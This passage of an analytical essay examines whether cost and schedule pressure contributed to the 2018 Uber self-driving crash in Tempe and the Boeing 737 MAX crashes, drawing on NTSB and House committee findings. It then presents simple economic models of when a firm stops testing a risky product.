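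Both descriptions can be true if 73 uneventful trips had persuaded her that she could safely look away. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, gave roughly this explanation in a separate statement. It does not excuse her, but an employer with hundreds of operators has to expect that some will behave like this, and Uber had already caught 18 doing so.

Landsberg applied the same idea to Uber's managers, suggesting that they dropped the second operator because the car was doing as well as expected or better. Internal figures that journalists obtained make this doubtful.

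### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was visually distracted by her personal phone throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate mechanisms for addressing their automation complacency. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing as contributing factors.

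The NTSB did not name cost pressure as a cause of the Tempe crash, and its nineteen findings do not mention a deadline or a competitor. Citing Tempe as a crash caused by cost-cutting therefore goes beyond the official investigation. The omission does not rule out cost pressure, because the board was mainly investigating which safeguards had failed. It recorded a business reason only for the removal of the second operator, because Uber gave one.

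It also concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. So even if Uber, in its hurry, left the operator without support, she could probably still have prevented Herzberg's death.

### Waymo, mileage and the chief executive's ride

Uber was behind Waymo. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, according to Inverse's *Uber's Self-Driving Car Crisis Began Before Arizona Crash*, and Uber set up its self-driving unit only in 2015. Wakabayashi's *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (2018), a New York Times article based on internal documents, contrasted Uber's target of 13 miles per driver intervention with Waymo's average of nearly 5,600 miles in California.

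Lee (2018) cautioned that the two figures may not be directly comparable, but different definitions are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 400 times. Uber had improved, if its own figures are comparable over time. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* reported a rate of about one intervention per mile in Arizona in early March 2017.

Uber's plans assumed a much better car than this. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) noted that the company intended to start a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018, and that it hoped to stop paying drivers and to go public. Lee added that Uber had ordered 24,000 Volvos for the programme in November 2017. A company in that position can easily come to see each month of delay as a loss, like the hypothetical robotaxi company with its $12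 million a month.

Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in 2017, had considered closing the self-driving unit, according to a New York Times report that Boing Boing (2018) quoted. He changed his mind, but the Arizona team saw his planned visit as a critical chance to show progress. Business Insider reported that the visit was to include a demonstration ride around April 2018. The threat of closure may have been fading by then. ABC15 reported that Uber's executives had left a meeting days before the crash convinced that they should continue with self-driving cars.

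Business Insider's article makes the most serious allegation, that Uber turned off emergency braking partly to give Khosrowshahi a smooth ride. It drew on internal documents and seven unnamed current and former employees. In November 2017 a member of the product team circulated a goal of only one "bad experience" per ride for a big year-end demonstration. BuzzFeed News had reported that Uber counted hard braking as a bad experience. Two days after the goal went out, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. They restored some of the swerving within weeks, but not the hard braking.

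The email gave safety as the reason for the change, although the timing is suspicious. The engineers argued that sudden manoeuvres were dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention, and they told the NTSB's investigators much the same. Two days is also very little time for a product document to lead to such a change, and the engineers may have been discussing it for weeks. The demonstration might have made the decision more welcome to managers without causing it.

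The case that schedule pressure led Uber to remove the second operator is stronger, because it rests partly on Uber's own explanation that it wanted more cars on the road. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reported that the change doubled the miles a pair of drivers could log. Morris, again citing the New York Times, wrote that some employees had raised safety concerns about the change.

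Wages are unlikely to have been the main reason Uber removed the second operator. The fleet made about 50,000 trips along the Tempe route, totalling about 560,000 miles. At roughly $1 a mile, a second person on every trip would have cost about $560,000. Business Insider's sources put the unit's spending at $600 million a year, so this is about a third of one day's spending. Trained operators were probably the scarce resource, since each needed at least three weeks of instruction. If so, Uber gave up a safety layer to speed up testing, and the savings were incidental.

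The emphasis on mileage may also have discouraged operators from taking the wheel when they should, because each intervention worsens the figures if managers judge a programme by how far its cars go without human help. Uber admitted in its safety report, which Business Insider quoted, that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". Former staff also described large bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, though Uber replied that only a few people had been eligible and that it had ended them. Neither the bonuses nor the emphasis on mileage explains why the operator in Tempe was watching television.

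Nobody has produced comparable evidence about City Safety. A company with no competitors and no deadline might have switched it off for the same technical reasons, but it could more easily have spent a few months making City Safety work with its self-driving system before sending the cars out. Uber eventually lost the race to develop driverless cars, and in October 2023 it began offering rides in Waymo's in Phoenix.

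### What Uber changed, and whether waiting would have helped

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car's stopping distance is about a third of what it is at 44 mph. Each car again had two operators, and City Safety stayed on. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also created a separate safety department and let any employee request a halt to testing.

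The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. It no longer waited a second before emergency braking, and it braked hard even when that could only make a crash less severe. Uber also let the braking build up four times as quickly. The car would have hit Herzberg at a little over 20 mph with the braking changes alone, by the same rough calculation as before.

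Uber ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. This version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, at a distance of about 290 feet. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and began to brake more than four seconds before impact. According to Uber, the car would not have hit her with this version.

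Six months of work had apparently removed the fault, which suggests that waiting until September would have saved Herzberg's life. But Uber ran this test itself, on a crash that its engineers had been studying since March. The result is good evidence that they fixed this fault, but weak evidence about how the new software would have handled other people on other roads. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it stopped suppressing the brakes, but it was then testing at up to 25 mph, and the original worry was about cars travelling at up to 45 mph.

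In the six months its cars were off the road, Uber commissioned an outside review and answered questions from federal investigators. Without the crash, it might have spent those months driving more laps, and 50,000 trips along the route had not led it to fix the problem. However, the *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that Uber had planned some of its changes before the crash, but does not specify which. If they included keeping an object's earlier positions, a fairly short delay might have been enough.

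Several of the missing safeguards would not have delayed testing. Uber had employed second operators until the previous autumn, and it already had the cameras. In March 2018 it could have kept collecting data in Tempe with two people in each car and a supervisor watching some of the video, although with fewer cars on the road. After the crash, Uber had no cars on public roads for nine months. At its usual rate, the unit would have spent about $450 million in that time.

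## How a promise to airlines shaped the 737 MAX

Boeing sold the 737 MAX to airlines years before it flew, partly by promising that pilots of the previous model, the 737 NG, could switch to it without simulator training. The evidence of commercial pressure is more direct than in Uber's case, because the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records on the MAX from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. The records show fairly clearly how the promise reached Boeing's engineers, but much less clearly why Boeing let MCAS rely on a single sensor, which was probably the choice that mattered most.

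### New engines on an old aircraft

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of the A320 with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing did not seem worried at first. James Albaugh, the head of its commercial aircraft business, told employees in January 2011 that it was hard to make a business case for putting new engines on the 737. He expected Boeing to design a new small aircraft instead.

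That spring, according to a New York Times report that the House committee cites, the chief executive of American Airlines phoned Boeing's chief executive to warn him that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. American had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. In July it ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and agreed to buy 200 737s from Boeing, 100 of the existing model and 100 of a version with new engines that Boeing had not yet launched. By the end of August Boeing had launched the new version, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft.

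One industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost Boeing about $3 billion and a new aircraft about $10 billion. Boeing's choice of new engines was not reckless in itself, since Airbus had also put new engines on an old design and airlines had been flying 737s since the 1960s. But the 737 sits low because it was designed when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage by hand. The engines of the 737 NG cleared the ground by only 17 inches, compared with 29 for Boeing's 757. To fit larger engines, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings, and lengthened the nose gear by about 8 inches.

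This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, or loses lift. With its nose already high, the MAX tended to pitch up further. In one test manoeuvre the FAA requires, pilots pulling back on the control column felt the resistance slacken, when it should have changed smoothly. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software.

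### A promise about the regulator's decision

The FAA has five levels of training for pilots who move to a new version of an aircraft they already fly. Pilots at Level A read about the differences. Level B adds instruction such as a lecture or a computer course, with a test at the end, and Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted pilots moving to the MAX to need Level B at most.

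In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American customer for the MAX. Under the contract, if the FAA required simulator training, Boeing would have to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX it delivered. By January 2017 Southwest had 200 on firm order and options on another 191, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

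A clause like this makes some safety features much more expensive than they look. Suppose adding a new cockpit warning has a one in ten chance of leading the FAA to require simulator sessions. On average, the warning would cost Boeing $20 million to $39 million in discounts to Southwest, even if it cost almost nothing to build. An engineer who wanted the warning would have to justify that sum, however well the warning worked.

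By 2013 the promise had become an engineering requirement. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that Level B training was a "design objective". In May 2013 he emailed senior colleagues a list of 14 open risks and design studies, including the goal of keeping pilot training to 16 hours of Level B or less. One of the threats he listed was an autopilot change that resulted from adding MCAS.

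Meanwhile, a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to their minutes, presenting it as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to call it MCAS inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system that also adjusted the tail. An entry in a company database described the problem as "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". An authorised representative, a Boeing employee who does approval work for the FAA, agreed to the plan.

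Boeing told the committee in 2020 that it had not hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly mentioned the system by name to the FAA and foreign regulators and had called it new. The committee accepted that regulators knew of MCAS, that it was technically part of speed trim, and that no senior officials had attended the meeting. But the employees had written down their reasons, which were about cost, scrutiny and training.

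In July 2014 Boeing announced in a press release that pilots of the 737 NG "will not require a simulator course to transition to the 737 MAX". The FAA was still questioning this, and did not provisionally approve Level B training until August 2016. For two years Boeing was publicly promising a decision that belonged to its regulator. Going back on the promise would have been difficult. In February 2015 the 737's chief technical pilot warned colleagues that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers, because there were not enough simulators.

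The approved course was even shorter than Boeing had planned, about two hours by the FAA's estimate. Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for their part in it. When some foreign airlines asked about simulator training in 2017, the chief technical pilot opposed it and talked at least one of them out of it. That December, he wrote to a colleague that he saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$".

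### How MCAS grew

MCAS operated when the pilots were flying manually, the flaps (panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing) were retracted, and a sensor showed a high angle of attack. It then tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they let go of the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

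Boeing already had a safer version of MCAS on its KC-46 military tanker. That version took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and had limited power. Pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick. The MAX also had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its MCAS used only one at a time.

Boeing first designed MCAS on the MAX for high-speed conditions that airline pilots hardly ever meet. It activated only when both the g-force and the angle of attack were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016 managers approved a version that worked at those speeds and could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. In the version Boeing delivered, a false reading from one sensor was enough to set off MCAS soon after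 take-off.

Teal approved the expansion. He told the committee's staff that he had relied on his engineers and had not known that MCAS used one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. Some of the engineers had noticed the danger. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, someone else asked what would happen if the angle reading was faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that the pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning with the stabiliser far out of position.

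Teal also had not heard of the 2012 simulator result that a Boeing test pilot had called catastrophic. Boeing included it in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. According to the document, pilots typically reacted in about four seconds, but a pilot who took more than 10 seconds could not stop the aircraft from going dangerously fast. At least four authorised representatives knew of the result. It raised the obvious question of how many airline pilots would react slowly, especially if they had never heard of MCAS.

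Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in time if the MCAS flight-control software activated when it shouldn't. The company therefore classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The category determines how much protection a design must have. After expanding MCAS, Boeing had pilots try the new version in a simulator and kept the same category. It later admitted to the FAA that it had not redone its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed.

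About three hours after the meeting where managers approved the expansion of MCAS, the chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove the system from the flight crew manual. Boeing told the FAA that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight, which had been true of the earlier version. The FAA official who agreed to the removal did not know about the expansion, and the House committee could not determine whether the chief technical pilot did.

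Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, later said that manuals should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft and leave out unnecessary details of its systems. This principle is sensible, since nobody can memorise every function of an airliner. But Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots to correct MCAS if it went wrong, so they needed to know about it.

Cost and the training promise also kept equipment out of the cockpit. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding synthetic airspeed, a computer-calculated speed that can be checked against the measured one, which Boeing's 787 already had. Managers refused because of the cost and because it might have endangered Level B training. A modern crew-alerting system helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the MAX from having one, arguing that installing it would be impractical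 and expensive.

Boeing had also considered adding a cockpit light for MCAS, but used an existing speed-trim light instead. The new light would have shown that MCAS had failed to activate, so it probably would not have lit up in either crash. But pilots would at least have learned from it that MCAS existed.

### Two flights

On October 28, 2018, the day before the first crash, a Lion Air mechanic fitted a second-hand angle-of-attack sensor to the left side of the aircraft. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor read about 20 degrees too high and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, worked out what to do. The crew used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, then adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention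 the cutout switches.

The next morning's crew faced the same fault without the third pilot. The captain's control column began shaking to warn of a stall as the aircraft left the ground, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They corrected it, and after a second activation they extended the flaps again for almost two minutes. This stopped MCAS, which cannot operate with the flaps out, though the crew probably did not realise why. They then retracted the flaps, and MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The crew did not fully reverse the last few activations.

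Soon after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, its left sensor suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The crew knew about the earlier crash, and after MCAS had activated twice they apparently used the cutout switches. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact they seem to have turned the electric motor back on, presumably to bring the nose up. They used it twice, very briefly. Five seconds later MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived.

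In both crashes, the false sensor reading that activated MCAS also triggered a stall warning and made the displayed speeds and altitudes disagree. Boeing relied on alert pilots to back up a single sensor, but the sensor's failure also distracted them, so the two safeguards were not independent.

### The clock, the test hours and the factory

Senior managers kept a clock in the MAX programme's conference room that counted down to the aircraft's first power-up and first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, the programme's general manager, called it an "excitement generator", but also said it reminded people of the schedule. After the first flight, in 2016, Boeing rewarded Teal with restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule. Any project of this size has deadlines, so the clock is weak evidence that anyone skipped a test.

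The House committee found that Boeing cut testing to lower the programme's costs. In 2012, the company removed 2,000 work hours from regression testing of the aircraft's electronics, which checks that changes have not broken something that used to work. It also considered removing 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours in an engineering simulator. In its findings, the committee did not connect any of these hours with MCAS.

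The sums involved were small compared with the profits Boeing expected. The committee cites an estimate by the credit-rating agency Moody's that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX. At the peak rate of 52 aircraft a month, that would be $624 million to $780 million a month, but the true figure for the MAX was lower because some of those aircraft were still the older model. If an hour of testing cost $200, which is only a guess, the 2,000 hours saved would have cost $400,000, or about 3% of the profit on one aircraft.

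A delay before launch would only have postponed most of that monthly profit, unless airlines had switched to Airbus. The maximum value of the Southwest clause was less than that of three weeks of peak production. The simulator promise probably benefited Boeing more by attracting orders than by avoiding the discount.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the MAX factory in Renton, Washington, wrote to the general manager of the 737 programme that pressure to keep up production was harming quality and safety. He added that for the first time in his life he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. They met five weeks later, and Pierson argued that the military would stop production over problems like these. According to Pierson, the general manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production, and three months later the Lion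 Air aircraft crashed.

Pierson's story is good evidence of pressure in the factory, but it doesn't explain MCAS, which would have behaved the same way on a perfectly built aircraft. The sensor that failed on the Lion Air flight had come from another aircraft via a repair shop in Florida.

### What the investigations blamed

The NTSB focused on the assumption about pilots. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced MCAS's movement of the stabiliser, but not the other warnings that a failed sensor would produce. "That's the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator," Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, told reporters, according to Arkansas Online (2019). The board made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that it require manufacturers to consider every warning that might accompany a failure, on all airliners as well as the MAX, and that it develop better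 ways to check how pilots actually respond.

The board also found that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance and that Boeing used them for all its models. Boeing apparently made the same assumption about pilots on aircraft it sold without this promise, which weakens the case that cost pressure alone was to blame. Long before the MAX, a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry had found that the methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

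An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examined the certification in 2019. The committee quotes the panel's finding that information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments, through separate groups, and that Boeing did not update some certification documents after the expansion. The panel believed that if the FAA's specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required a formal paper on it. That paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots move with the control column. The FAA's files on the MAX contain 88 such papers, none specifically about MCAS.

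Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash criticised the decision to leave MCAS out of the manuals. A crew that did not know about MCAS might mistake it for speed trim, which moves the stabiliser more slowly. Investigators also rejected photographs said to show the sensor repair, because they were of a different aircraft. Ethiopia's interim report of March 2020 described a similar sequence of false sensor readings and repeated MCAS activations on an aircraft with no known faults before the flight.

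Boeing argued that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure, according to Koenig and Krisher's Associated Press report, *Safety board*. This argument has some merit. The crew on the flight to Jakarta used the cutout switches and survived, but their captain's incomplete log entry left the next crew without a vital clue. By the time of the Ethiopian flight, the FAA had instructed pilots to leave the motor disconnected for the rest of the flight, but the crew seem to have reconnected it. Their captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's own MAX simulator.

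A different action by a mechanic or a pilot might well have prevented either crash, but an airliner has to survive ordinary mistakes. Both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and the crew that survived had an extra pilot. Boeing had also left the Lion Air crew without a warning that the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The MAX was supposed to give this alert, but it did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing had discovered the problem in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and told neither the airlines nor the FAA until after the Lion Air crash.

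The NTSB's chairman pointed out that the agency's 2019 report did not analyse the pilots' actions, so neither Boeing nor its critics can cite it as a judgment of the crews.

After the first crash, the FAA reviewed its own certification of MCAS. In a draft from February 2019, it found that Boeing had complied with the rules, although it questioned the assumptions about how fast pilots react. The finding of compliance may well be correct, since FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume a prompt response. But a company can follow every rule and still release an aircraft without a test that it had good reason to run.

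In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and repeatedly said it lacked the data to justify grounding them. In January 2019, less than six weeks before the second crash, Boeing was still arguing that pilots needed only Level A training on MCAS, which they could complete by reading.

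Money plays a larger part in the House committee's account than in the technical investigations. The committee's Republicans called the Democratic staff's report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The emails and minutes the report quotes are Boeing's own, but the committee's interpretation of them warrants more caution, particularly where it uses what employees wrote to explain why the aircraft crashed.

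### Which links to cost are on record

| Decision | Reason on record | Link to the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Describing MCAS as part of speed trim | Cost, certification and training | Fuller scrutiny would probably have exposed the danger |
| Rejecting synthetic airspeed | Cost and the training promise | Might have reduced confusion |
| Leaving out modern crew alerting | Expense and impracticality | Might have reduced confusion |
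| Removing MCAS from the manual | MCAS supposedly operated only far outside normal flight | Pilots did not know about it |
| Cutting 2,000 test hours | Cost | None shown |
| Expanding MCAS in 2016 | Handling near a stall, needed for certification | Direct |
| Using one sensor | None found | Direct |

The written evidence of cost pressure is strongest for Boeing's decisions about what to tell people and which extra equipment to fit, and weakest for the two decisions that led most directly to the crashes, which were to expand MCAS and to have it rely on a single sensor. Boeing expanded MCAS to meet a safety requirement, and the committee's findings include no document in which anyone rejected a second sensor to save money.

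Boeing may have relied on a single sensor to avoid new pilot training. Software that compares two sensors has to do something when they disagree, such as switching itself off and telling the pilots, and a new warning might have required training. Engineers who expected pilots to react within four seconds may also have seen no need for a second sensor. Boeing had already built an MCAS that used two sensors for the tanker, which makes the choice harder to excuse but does not show which explanation is right.

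The evidence that MCAS was removed from the manual to save money is mixed. The request to the FAA did not mention money, but the 2013 minutes had linked MCAS to training costs, and the man who made the request later boasted of the money he saved Boeing by keeping airlines out of simulators. The committee found it difficult to know whether Boeing had intended to deceive anyone or had simply shown poor judgement.

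Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, more than four times the estimated cost of designing a new aircraft, according to calculations by William Lazonick, an economist whom the committee cites. He suggested that the buybacks may have left too little money for testing and safety analysis. But the figures are at least as consistent with a company that could easily have paid for more tests and did not think it needed them.

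The test that the NTSB found missing would have cost Boeing little. The company had the simulators and test pilots, its own staff had asked in writing about a faulty sensor, and adding the other warnings to the exercise might have taken a few days. A bad result would have been far more expensive, because Boeing might have had to redesign MCAS or tell Southwest and every other customer that their pilots needed simulator training after all. Boeing recommended that training in January 2020, while the fleet was grounded.

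## How a firm decides when to stop testing

A firm that cares only about money will test a dangerous product for a while because accidents are expensive, but it will eventually stop because a product earns nothing during testing. A simple model shows when the firm stops and what changes that timing. The model is illustrative, with invented numbers and a single firm that has no competitors.

### The stopping point

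Suppose a firm is testing a driverless car, and the market is worth V to it at release. The chance of a serious accident after release starts at p₀ and shrinks at a steady rate k with each month of testing. After T months the residual risk is

p(T) = p₀·exp(−kT)

If the accident happens, the firm loses L. This is its internalised loss, the part of the accident's total cost that falls on the firm. The firm also prefers money now to money later, so each month of delay takes a fraction r, the monthly discount rate, off the value of the whole project. It chooses T to make this value as large as possible:

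exp(−rT)·[V − p(T)·L]

Another month of testing lowers the expected loss by about k·p·L, but postponing the launch costs the firm r·(V − p·L). The firm should stop when the two are equal. Rearranging gives the risk at which it stops:

p* = [r/(k + r)]·(V/L)

The second part, V/L, compares what the firm stands to gain with what it stands to lose. The first part compares the cost of waiting with the speed at which testing removes risk, and it is small if the firm is patient or its tests are good. The starting risk is not in the formula at all. A firm with a more dangerous car tests it for longer, but releases it at the same risk. The time this takes is

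T* = (1/k)·ln(p₀/p*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio p₀/p* is the number of times smaller the risk has to become, and the rest of the formula converts that into months.

If V is $1 billion, L is $5 billion, k is 0.10, r is 0.01 and p₀ is 0.5, the firm stops testing after about 33 months, at a residual risk of 1.8%. The imaginary robotaxi company had a similar amount at stake, because the $140 million a year it hoped to save is worth about $1.2 billion when discounted at 1% a month.

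| Months of testing | Residual risk | Expected loss removed by another month | Cost of another month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15% | $75 million | $2.5 million |
| 24 | 4.5% | $23 million | $7.7 million |
| 33 | 1.8% | $9.2 million | $9.1 million |
| 47 | 0.45% | $2.3 million | $9.8 million |

At this rate of testing, the risk halves about every seven months. If V doubles or L halves, the firm accepts twice the risk, 3.6%, and stops testing about seven months sooner. The basic model leaves out the cost of a testing team. Adding a team that costs $10 million a month and disbands at release has the same effect as doubling V. If the firm expected to lose less than about $180 million in an accident, it would release the car on the first day, with a 50% chance of an accident.

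Now suppose the accident would cost $20 billion in total, counting everyone's losses. A firm that took all of those losses into account would test for about 47 months and stop at a risk of 0.45%. By stopping at 33 months instead, the firm gains about $42 million in present value, while other people's expected losses rise by about $153 million.

But if customers and other road users together gained $3 billion from the car, the total gain, including the firm's, would be $4 billion against a possible loss of $20 billion. The ratio of gain to loss would be the same as the firm's own, so 33 months of testing would be right for everybody. If customers and other road users gained more than $3 billion, the firm would be testing for too long.

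### Release rules for ordinary software

Software engineers have used models like this since about 1980, when Okumoto and Goel published a rule for finding the cheapest release date. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) restates the rule. In the model, a program contains an expected number of faults, a, and testers find each one at a rate b, so they find many at first and fewer later. Fixing a fault costs more after release than before. The firm should stop testing when another month of it would cost more than the firm expects to save by finding faults before release.

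Suppose a program has 100 faults, testers find 10% of the remaining faults each month, each fault costs $10,000 more to fix after release, and testing costs $20,000 a month. Testing then has to find at least two faults a month to pay for itself. The number found falls to two a month after 16 months, when about 20 faults remain, and the firm should release the program despite them. If testing cost more than $100,000 a month, the firm should not test at all.

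Awasthi and Chaudhary say that the monthly cost can include the cost of being late. *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990) likewise counts lost business as a cost of testing, and customer dissatisfaction as a cost of releasing the software.

A rule that adds up repair costs works well for a program with many small faults but poorly for an airliner, where one fault can matter more than all the others combined. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) makes a related objection, that the decision should depend on how likely a user is to encounter a bug rather than on how many bugs remain. For example, a hundred faults in a menu nobody opens may do less harm than one fault in the brakes.

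### Repair after release

A software company can often repair its product after selling it. Writing a patch costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million, and sending it out costs almost nothing. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) showed that a vendor with a large market therefore has a reason to release a buggier program early and patch it later.

They also found that a monopolist would release its program later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, so profit does not always make firms hurry. This finding fits the example above, in which a firm that ignores large benefits to its customers tests for too long.

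Testing can also continue after the launch. In the model in *Postrelease Testing And Software Release Policy For Enterprise-level Systems* (Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob, 2012), a firm that does this releases earlier and with more undetected bugs, yet its customers experience fewer failures. In *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024) studied bug bounties, which are payments to hackers who report security flaws privately. In their model a bounty programme makes an earlier release profitable, but they doubt that this would hold for a company that cannot check the reports and send out fixes quickly. They advise companies to use bounties as a supplement to their own testing.

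*Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* compares versions of the Firefox web browser from before and after it moved to a shorter release cycle in 2010 and 2011, which left less time for testing. The results are fairly reassuring. Users did not encounter significantly more bugs, and developers fixed bugs faster, although the program crashed sooner after people started using it. These results may not apply to autonomous systems, though, because a user can usually just reopen a browser after it crashes.

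Suppose the driverless car firm's $5 billion loss consists of $1 billion for the first accident and $4 billion for later accidents with the same cause. If the firm can reliably repair every car after the first accident, it has only $1 billion at stake. It would then stop testing after 17 months instead of 33, at a risk of 9%. If the first accident accounted for the whole $5 billion, being able to repair the cars afterwards would not justify releasing them any earlier.

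A repair made after the first accident does not help the people in that accident. If a firm can repair faults cheaply after release, it has a good reason to release early when the first failures are minor, somebody notices them, and the firm can fix the fault before it does serious harm. MCAS met none of these conditions. The first failure in airline service that Boeing learned of was the Lion Air crash, and the repair was not ready before the second crash.

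Firms may also release early even when they expect to pay for more of the failures themselves. *Patching the Cloud* compares a vendor that runs its software on its own computers with one whose customers run it on theirs. The first vendor bears a larger share of the cost of defects, but in the model it still releases earlier, with more defects. It also earns a larger profit, so it may release earlier because V has risen along with L. By contrast, a rule that made firms pay more for accidents would raise L without raising V.

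### The value of waiting

A firm that cannot undo a decision has another reason to delay it. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory now yields an expected profit of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the expected profit is worth $386 today. So the firm should wait, even though building now is profitable.

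The extra $86 is the option value of waiting, which the firm gives up when it commits. This value can be large. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until an irreversible project is worth twice what it costs. Their result concerns projects whose value and cost fluctuate, so it is not a safety margin for cars or aircraft.

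The stopping model leaves out this kind of value because its tests never produce a surprise. Suppose that, after 33 months, the firm's 1.8% risk consists of a 5% chance that the car has a serious flaw, which would cause an accident 36% of the time. Releasing the car now is worth $910 million on average, and another month of ordinary testing would not increase that. If a new kind of test could show within a month whether the flaw exists, the firm could cancel the car if it did. The project would then be worth about $940 million on average, even after the delay, so the new test is worth about $30 million.

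The simulator exercise that the NTSB found missing at Boeing would have been a test of this kind.

Waiting has option value only if the firm learns something in the meantime. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing, which means learning from using a technology on a larger scale. If people can discover a harm only through use, a long delay may teach them very little. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) argues that in this case society should generally adopt the technology sooner, so that it discovers the problems. The argument is strongest when society can withdraw the technology, although recalling a firm's cars cannot reverse deaths that accidents have already caused.

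*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that can release an algorithm to everyone or try it on some users first. The developer chooses a trial only if its own share of the expected harm is greater than what customers would pay. Because it ignores most of the harm to other people, it sometimes releases the algorithm to everyone when a trial would be better for society, and when it holds a trial, it includes too many users.

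Waiting is also less attractive if a competitor might take the market first. Pindyck gives this as a case where a firm may be right to invest at once.

### Mistakes that cost the firm money

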